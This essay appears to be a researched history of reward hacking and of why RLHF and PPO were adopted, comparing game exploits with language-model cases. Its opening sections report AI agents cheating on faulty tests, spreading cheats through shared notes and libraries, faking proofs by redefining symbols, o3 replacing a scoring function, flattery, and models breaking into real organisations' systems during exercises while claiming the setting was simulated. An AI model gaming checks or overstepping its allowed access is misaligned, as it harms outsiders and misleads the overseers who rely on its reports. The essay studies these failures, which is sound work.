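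The effect on later tasks is less clear. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The cheating therefore seems to depend on the text in the agent's context, unlike the lasting changes Anthropic found after training.

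Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% cheated if it marked the cheat as accepted. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and ran the first 14 on a single model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other teams of agents.

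Exploits can also start without an experimenter's help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that wrote mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One agent found that by redefining the symbols in a theorem, it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes. The technology site tbreak reports that in the first documented run, the group solved 37 problems honestly, then faked solutions to the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents protested, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the exploit.

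Proof checkers are among the most reliable graders, and this one correctly checked a proof of the wrong statement. The mistake resembles the simulator bugs that let hide-and-seek agents surf on boxes.

It is still uncertain how much agents influence one another outside experiments. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models that had been exchanging messages through an internal company system attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on their tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* presents evidence suggesting that bad behaviour spread among OpenAI's agents through a message board. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged those agents without leading any honest ones to cheat.

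### Environments that were not sealed

The game experiments relied on the unstated assumption that whatever the agent did stayed inside the program, so researchers could let an exploit run and fix it afterwards. The boat in CoastRunners could catch fire without hurting anyone, and Baker and colleagues could keep hide-and-seek agents in the play area with a penalty.

In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which this assumption failed. Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

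In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to believe everything was simulated, because they wrote so in their reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Editing the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue the task, and had been reckless about possible harm.

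The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it decided that the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the attempt. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

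Here the models pursued the goal they had been given rather than gaming a score, but they did so through systems their evaluators never meant them to touch. Anthropic found no sign of other goals or of concealment. Krakovna and colleagues had expected real-world designers to make wrong assumptions, much as the designers of simulators had. They had not considered an agent that would write "this is a simulation" while acting on the real world. That statement made the case harder to interpret. It is also a reason for caution about o3's ten "no" answers, because what a model writes about its own behaviour is evidence but can be misleading.

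### Game cases beside language-model cases

"Foretold" in the table means that games had shown the same mechanism, or that researchers had predicted it from them.

| Games and simulators | Language models | Foretold? | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles to collect targets | Code that works only for the tested inputs | Yes | The model can often say what the task was for |
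| Robot hand seems to hold an object | Summaries copy whole sentences | Yes | Most copied summaries really were accurate |
| Pong annotators reward hitting the ball | Users reward flattery | Partly | Pong has a true score to compare with |
| Frozen reward models on Atari | Long answers, goblins | Yes | The goblins spread beyond the rewarded setting |
| GenProg deletes the answer files | o3 replaces the scoring function | Yes | GenProg made random changes, while o3 wrote out a plan |
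| Hide-and-seek agents surf on boxes | Agents redefine a theorem's symbols | Yes | Other agents copied the exploit from a library |
| Hiders leave the play area | Models attack real systems during exercises | Partly | Outsiders suffered the harm |
| No counterpart | Cheating leads to unrelated misconduct | No | Game agents had no unrelated behaviour |
| Evolution copies successful designs | Agents copy a cheat they have read | No | Evolution needs selection, while reading changes no weights |
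| No counterpart | A model says that its plan breaks the user's intent | No | Game agents could not describe an intent |

### Were the parallels picked in hindsight?

The table proves little by itself, because anyone could find matching pairs in two collections this large. DeepMind's list alone held about 60 game cases, and language models have since produced many incidents.

But researchers made several of the predictions before language models showed the behaviour. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned in 2016 that agents might interfere with the measurement of their own reward, nine years before METR described o3 doing so. OpenAI's warning about evaluators came eight years before the GPT-4o update. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their models were "incentivized to exploit" quirks in the labelling process. They had already seen the copying, so their remark counts as a prediction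 only of later cases, such as flattery.

Some predictions also turned out badly. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that demonstrations or a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Chatbots are now trained with a great deal of both and still game their tests. METR's explanation is that the scored tasks resemble the RL environments where models learn to get high scores more than the settings where they learn to follow instructions.

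The evidence is also mixed for the expectation that more capable systems would game more. Rogero cites two comparisons that mostly support it, though each found one family of models that was an exception, and a third that found the opposite. Mythos Preview cheated less than the older Opus 4.6. Pan and colleagues saw sudden jumps in gaming in traffic simulations, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell from their results whether gaming rises suddenly or gradually, because they compared models only before and after RL.

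Experiments that fix their tasks in advance are better evidence than any list of incidents. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran every model through the same settings and counted honest behaviour as well as gaming. Vaid wrote down the main outcome and a predicted range for each hypothesis before each experiment. Both studies found frequent gaming, which is hard to explain by people remembering only the cases of gaming.

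These experiments are weak evidence of how often models cheat in everyday use, because their designers deliberately created opportunities to cheat. In Vaid's problems, an agent could not pass every test without cheating. METR's figure of 0.7% for o3 on HCAST comes from tasks that were not designed to elicit cheating, so it is probably a better guide to ordinary software work, at least for that 2025 model.

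## Why these methods were adopted

Developers trained chatbots with RLHF despite earlier published warnings about gamed objectives, and most used PPO even though simpler algorithms existed. Papers, code and interviews point to several causes, some better supported than others.

### One organisation and a few authors

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues could get the algorithm, code and language model they needed from their employer, OpenAI. It had released Gym, the standard interface for RL experiments, in 2016. In May 2017 it began publishing Baselines, its own versions of known RL algorithms. OpenAI (2017) explained that RL results were hard to reproduce because scores were noisy, bugs were subtle and many papers left out necessary tricks. Reliable code would help researchers avoid mistaking a win over a badly tuned algorithm for progress. PPO followed in July, when OpenAI announced that it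 had become its default RL algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance".

*OpenAI Baselines* (Dhariwal, Hesse and colleagues, 2017) has nine listed authors, including four of the five people who wrote the PPO paper. The table shows some of the people who worked on more than one of these projects.

| | PPO (2017) | Baselines (2017) | Preferences for robots and Atari (2017) | GPT-2 (2019) | Preferences for GPT-2 (2019) |
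|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alec Radford | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| John Schulman | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Prafulla Dhariwal | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Dario Amodei | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | | | Yes | | Yes |
| Tom Brown | | | Yes | | Yes |

The PPO paper and the 2019 preference paper have one author in common, Radford. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that Radford helped build a first language-model prototype in mid-2017, using an older kind of network called an LSTM. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

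These overlaps are easy to verify, but they don't show who chose PPO for GPT-2 or why. Ziegler and colleagues cite the Baselines version and give no reason for preferring it. Because their coworkers maintained a working PPO program, they presumably would have needed a reason to use anything else.

Researchers outside OpenAI also relied on its Baselines code. The blog post *OpenAI Baselines Refactored* (2018) called the library OpenAI's most important product, ahead of its Dota 2 agents and its robot hand. Even Henderson and colleagues, who showed how unreliable deep RL results were, ran most of their experiments with Baselines code on Gym tasks. OpenAI also taught PPO in a free course. The course page *Proximal Policy Optimization* requires a Gym environment and sets the clip range to 0.2 and the policy's learning rate to 0.0003, as in the 2017 robot tests.

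Schulman, PPO's first author, does not seem to have brought it to GPT-2. In Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 podcast interview, he said that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him and that he and his team turned to language models only after GPT-3. He told the podcast Talk RL, apparently in late 2022, that he was not a core contributor to InstructGPT but had helped with its RL infrastructure and training details. Manke, writing for the University of California, Berkeley, reports that he led the RL team that developed ChatGPT. His team was therefore well placed to keep using PPO.

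Staff also took the approach to other companies. Amodei and Brown co-founded Anthropic in 2021, which trained its early assistants with PPO, so its choice is weak independent evidence that PPO was the best option. Geoffrey Irving, who had led the 2019 project, left for DeepMind, which applied RLHF to its own language models in 2022. DeepMind, however, used A2C, the simpler method that PPO had beaten on Atari, as Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* noted in December 2022. Training on human preferences could evidently spread without PPO.

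Schulman himself moved to Anthropic in 2024, and by 2026 he was chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, according to *Lessons from John Schulman*.

### Groundwork for debate and amplification

The 2017 preference paper came from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano and colleagues began with the problem of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a suitable reward for either task, and an agent will often maximize a simple one without doing the task as intended. The researchers connected this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

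Ziegler and colleagues called reward learning for language "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". They thought language was especially important when a person needs an agent's explanation to judge something properly, and they cited proposals that depend on such explanations. In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for AI assistants, and a model then learns from the combined answer. Both require a way to train language models on expensive human judgements.

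Christiano remembers it similarly. He writes that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered such training impractical. He considered using only simulated feedback in the first project, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. He hoped to finish a language-model version by mid-2018 and an amplification prototype by the end of 2018, and says both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

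Christiano wrote this in 2023 in reply to critics, so he had a reason to stress the safety motive. But the 2017 and 2019 papers state the same motive, and they appeared before RLHF had any commercial success. The evidence for the motive is strong, but it explains only why the researchers wanted systems to learn from people, not why they used PPO.

The aim widened as the results improved. Christiano, who took over the team after Irving left, says the next paper refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which produced InstructGPT.

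### The cost of labels and memory

Ziegler's team bought its labels from Scale AI, which supplies people to label data. They sent Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. By the end of 2022, a typical reward model needed about 50,000 labelled comparisons. Hugging Face judged that companies could afford this but academic laboratories probably could not. It knew of only one large public dataset for general-purpose RLHF, released by Anthropic.

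Harder tasks needed more time per label. For WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that searched the web before answering, Schulman said a comparison might take half an hour. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons take 500 hours, and each one supplies only a single bit of information about which answer was better. The team also collected separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and coherence, but got little benefit from them. Schulman told Talk RL that the quality of the data often mattered more than details of the algorithm. If so, a laboratory with a working PPO program had good reason to work on its labels instead of trying other algorithms.

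PPO's other main drawback was its memory use. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that it can require four models at once: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every weight. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter for training and 2 for running. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic, which are trained, take 112 gigabytes each, and the other two, which are only run, take 14 each. The total is 252 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to process the text.

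Even with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models out of the chips' memory to train their 6.9-billion-parameter policy. Few university groups in 2022 had comparable equipment.

### ChatGPT and the recipe others copied

Schulman told Patel that the chat project that became ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, because people who ask questions usually want to ask follow-up questions. His team built the assistant on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI's main RL effort that year was still the instruction-following models it sold to developers, and many staff lost interest in chat for a while after seeing early versions of GPT-4. The chat team carried on and eventually combined the chat and instruction-following training data.

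Chat also made labelling easier. Labellers found it hard to say what it means to complete a text helpfully, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Schulman credits this with giving the model a more consistent personality.

When ChatGPT became a sensation, other developers had only partial instructions to follow. OpenAI had published the stages of InstructGPT's training, but the only training code it had released with the 2019 paper worked with the smallest GPT-2 and did not cover collecting labels during training. Open-source programmers supplied what was missing. Hugging Face says that TRL, a library for training language models with PPO, grew out of that 2019 code. CarperAI then expanded TRL into trlX, which by December 2022 could handle models of about 33 billion parameters.

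Hugging Face said developers chose PPO because it was mature. It had been around for a relatively long time, there were plenty of guides, and developers already had the hard job of spreading a huge model over many chips. A familiar algorithm gave them one less thing to debug. Hugging Face also saw no structural reason why other algorithms could not do better. Its account is good evidence of what practitioners thought at the time because it was building the tools.

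Companies that had doubted RLHF began to invest in it. Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023) reported that Cohere, previously sceptical, was trying hard to hire engineers who could build it. The timing suggests that ChatGPT persuaded them, though companies rarely publish their reasons.

Outsiders were copying a recipe without knowing which parts of it mattered. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something fairly close to ChatGPT without RL, by repeatedly having people edit the model's answers and training it on the edits. He thought a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. Outsiders could not have learned this from the published recipe.

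### Fewer models in memory

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why researchers looked for alternatives to PPO. PPO keeps three or four models in memory, and it must generate and score new answers throughout training. DPO, published in 2023, avoids both problems because it needs no critic or reward model and trains on comparisons collected in advance. The table applies the same rule of thumb to models of 7 billion parameters.

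| Method | Models in training | Models only run | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a program that checks answers | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a checking program and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |

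DPO halves the memory in this example. TRL added it, and developers used it for Zephyr 7B, Tulu 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Most of this happened before anyone had carefully compared DPO with a well-tuned PPO. When Xu and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, PPO performed better. So convenience explains DPO's early spread better than proof of superior results does, as it did with PPO.

GRPO also began as a way to save memory. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and used it to train R1, which it released in January 2025 with downloadable weights and a description of the training. A few months earlier, OpenAI had shown with its o1 model that RL could greatly improve reasoning, but it had not published the algorithm. As with ChatGPT, developers saw an impressive result and a method they could follow, but this method cost less to run. GRPO also suited checkable problems better than DPO did, because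 a program can score each new attempt at almost no cost.

Variants soon followed. The bilingual blog post *从 PPO 到 SAPO* (2026) ("From PPO to SAPO") lists DAPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and GSPO and SAPO from Alibaba's Qwen team, and describes each as an attempt to get the reward signal into the policy while limiting noise and computation. The variety caused confusion. In *A Deep Dive into RL for LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) complained that the field had no standard guidelines and that papers used inconsistent settings. Shengyi Huang, a co-author, lists CleanRL, a library of general deep RL algorithms, as an affiliation, and also led the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work.

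Other researchers also moved from robots and games to text. Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) describes how Ashvin Nair went from robotics at Berkeley and a 2017 internship at OpenAI to working on RL for o1 and o3. OpenAI's reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300. Careers like Nair's show that experience carried over, but not how much it influenced the choice of algorithm.

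### What developers disclose in 2026

The most detailed information about training algorithms comes from developers who release their models' weights. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* reports that nearly all the leading developers in this group use *asynchronous* RL, in which the model keeps generating answers while training updates it. This makes throughput two to three times as high, but some answers come from an outdated version of the model, a problem each developer handles differently.

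*Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?* gives examples. MiniMax-M2.5 uses CISPO, which caps the weight of each token. Ring-1T and GLM-5 drop samples whose probability ratio falls outside a set range. DeepSeek-V3.2 ignores bad answers whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. These rules all use the ratio between new and old probabilities that PPO inherited from TRPO, so the ratio has outlasted PPO's critic. In a December 2025 interview, summarised in daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*, Schulman discussed why value functions had fallen out of favour.

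Thinking Machines, Schulman's current company, still offers PPO's formula as a built-in option in its training service and publishes the code. Customers supply the advantages, which they can compute with a critic or by comparing several answers.

Companies can also disclose what they rewarded a model for, as OpenAI did for one faulty reward in its 2026 account of ChatGPT's goblins. This may matter more than the name of the algorithm to outsiders who want to judge a model's safety. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about a 2023 survey, argued that companies should reveal enough about their RLHF training for others to audit it and hold them to account.

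### The dispute over RLHF's effect on safety

In a 2023 post, Christiano defended RLHF research against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He mainly argued that researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. RLHF let them find out how training on human judgement fails in practice, and proposals such as debate need the same machinery. He also answered the objection that RLHF hides bad behaviour without fixing it. He replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or train models with deliberately weak human supervision and check the results with stronger supervision.

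The sharpest criticism was that RLHF had made language models profitable and so accelerated a dangerous technology. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

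Part of the gap came from different definitions. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that by 2–5%. They had no way to test their estimates of how ChatGPT's release affected the arrival of human-level AI, but the estimates were fairly close. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed that the release had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks.

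They also disagreed about whether a product like ChatGPT could have worked without RLHF, and some evidence bears on that.

- **Two OpenAI models.** Christiano had seen comparisons of text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. They suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter objected that average scores on ordinary tasks say little about how a model copes with users who are trying to make it misbehave.
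- **Bing's chatbot.** In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took this as proof that supervised training was not good enough for a product. But he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.
- **Schulman's later account.** His view that repeated supervised training could have come close supports Christiano. However, he also said it would have been difficult and that the process would have looked "a bit more like RL".

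This evidence suggests that RLHF improved the product and perhaps brought it out earlier, but it doesn't show that the product depended on RLHF. Christiano conceded two points to the critics. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but his estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He also thought the better argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped train language models at all.

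### Did PPO spread by inertia or because it worked?

Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that developers kept using PPO out of inertia. They write that early RLHF papers "cemented" its popularity, and they open their paper with Abraham Maslow's remark about treating everything as a nail when you have only a hammer. Developers may instead have kept PPO because it gave good results.

Earlier work on translation and other text tasks gives some support to the second account. Ahmadian and colleagues cite seven papers from 2016 to 2022 that reported high variance or failure when REINFORCE had to choose among many possible words. Anyone who knew the earliest of these papers in 2019 had reason to prefer a method built for stability. But those experiments had not started from strong pretrained models. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, nobody had tried aligning large language models with REINFORCE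 by treating a whole answer as one action before their 2024 paper. Julia Kreutzer, one of the paper's co-authors, had trained translation systems on human ratings in 2018.

The delay looks more like inertia. OpenAI's papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022 compared PPO with supervised training but not with another RL algorithm. DeepMind's use of A2C showed that an alternative could work, but Hugging Face knew of no outside attempt to reproduce it. RL4LMs, an open library released in 2022, supported several algorithms, and its developers ran about 2,000 experiments. Yet Ahmadian and colleagues did not publish their comparison of PPO with REINFORCE until 2024, five years after Ziegler's paper. They worked at Cohere, which had taken up RLHF late and had built less of its work on PPO.

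Skipping these comparisons may still have been sensible. The RL stage for Stiennon's larger summariser took about 320 GPU-days, so testing four algorithms with three seeds each would have taken about 3,840. If better labels brought larger gains, as Schulman believed, few laboratories would have paid for the tests.

In an interview, Schulman was describing the collection of comparisons, not PPO, when he said that the method "seems kind of dumb" and "so far is hard to beat". According to a one-line summary on another site, *John Schulman on PPO's second wave in the LLM era*, he said that PPO's ratio and clipping became useful for language models because of numerical errors, asynchronous training and other effects not anticipated in the original paper. This agrees with the experiments on mismatched training and inference engines, but the report is second-hand and Schulman is PPO's first author.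 Those benefits also can't explain the choice made in 2019, since nobody had foreseen them.

Both accounts are partly right. Training on human preferences spread because it produced models that people clearly preferred. PPO spread with it because it was available, familiar and good enough, and there is little evidence that anyone had shown it was the best choice. But the inertia was not very strong, and many developers switched within about a year once DPO and then GRPO offered working recipes that needed less compute.

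### Why the warnings did not slow adoption

The people who warned about gamed objectives were often also building RLHF. Amodei, Christiano and Schulman co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. Christiano and colleagues saw human feedback as a remedy for badly written rewards, and they expected fresh feedback during training to correct the learned reward.

They also expected the remaining faults and had a routine for handling them. Schulman told Talk RL that a policy will eventually find inputs that fool its reward model, and that this is worse than ordinary unfamiliar data because training searches for the errors. His answer was to refit the reward model on new comparisons. He worried less about labelers' random mistakes than about consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described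 RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

These statements show that developers knew the risk and thought they could manage it. Other reasons rest more on inference. The early failures were mild, mostly copied sentences and long-winded answers, while the benefits were large and immediate. A company that refused to use RLHF would still have had a model that made things up and ignored instructions. After ChatGPT, it would have had to compete with products that did these things less often.
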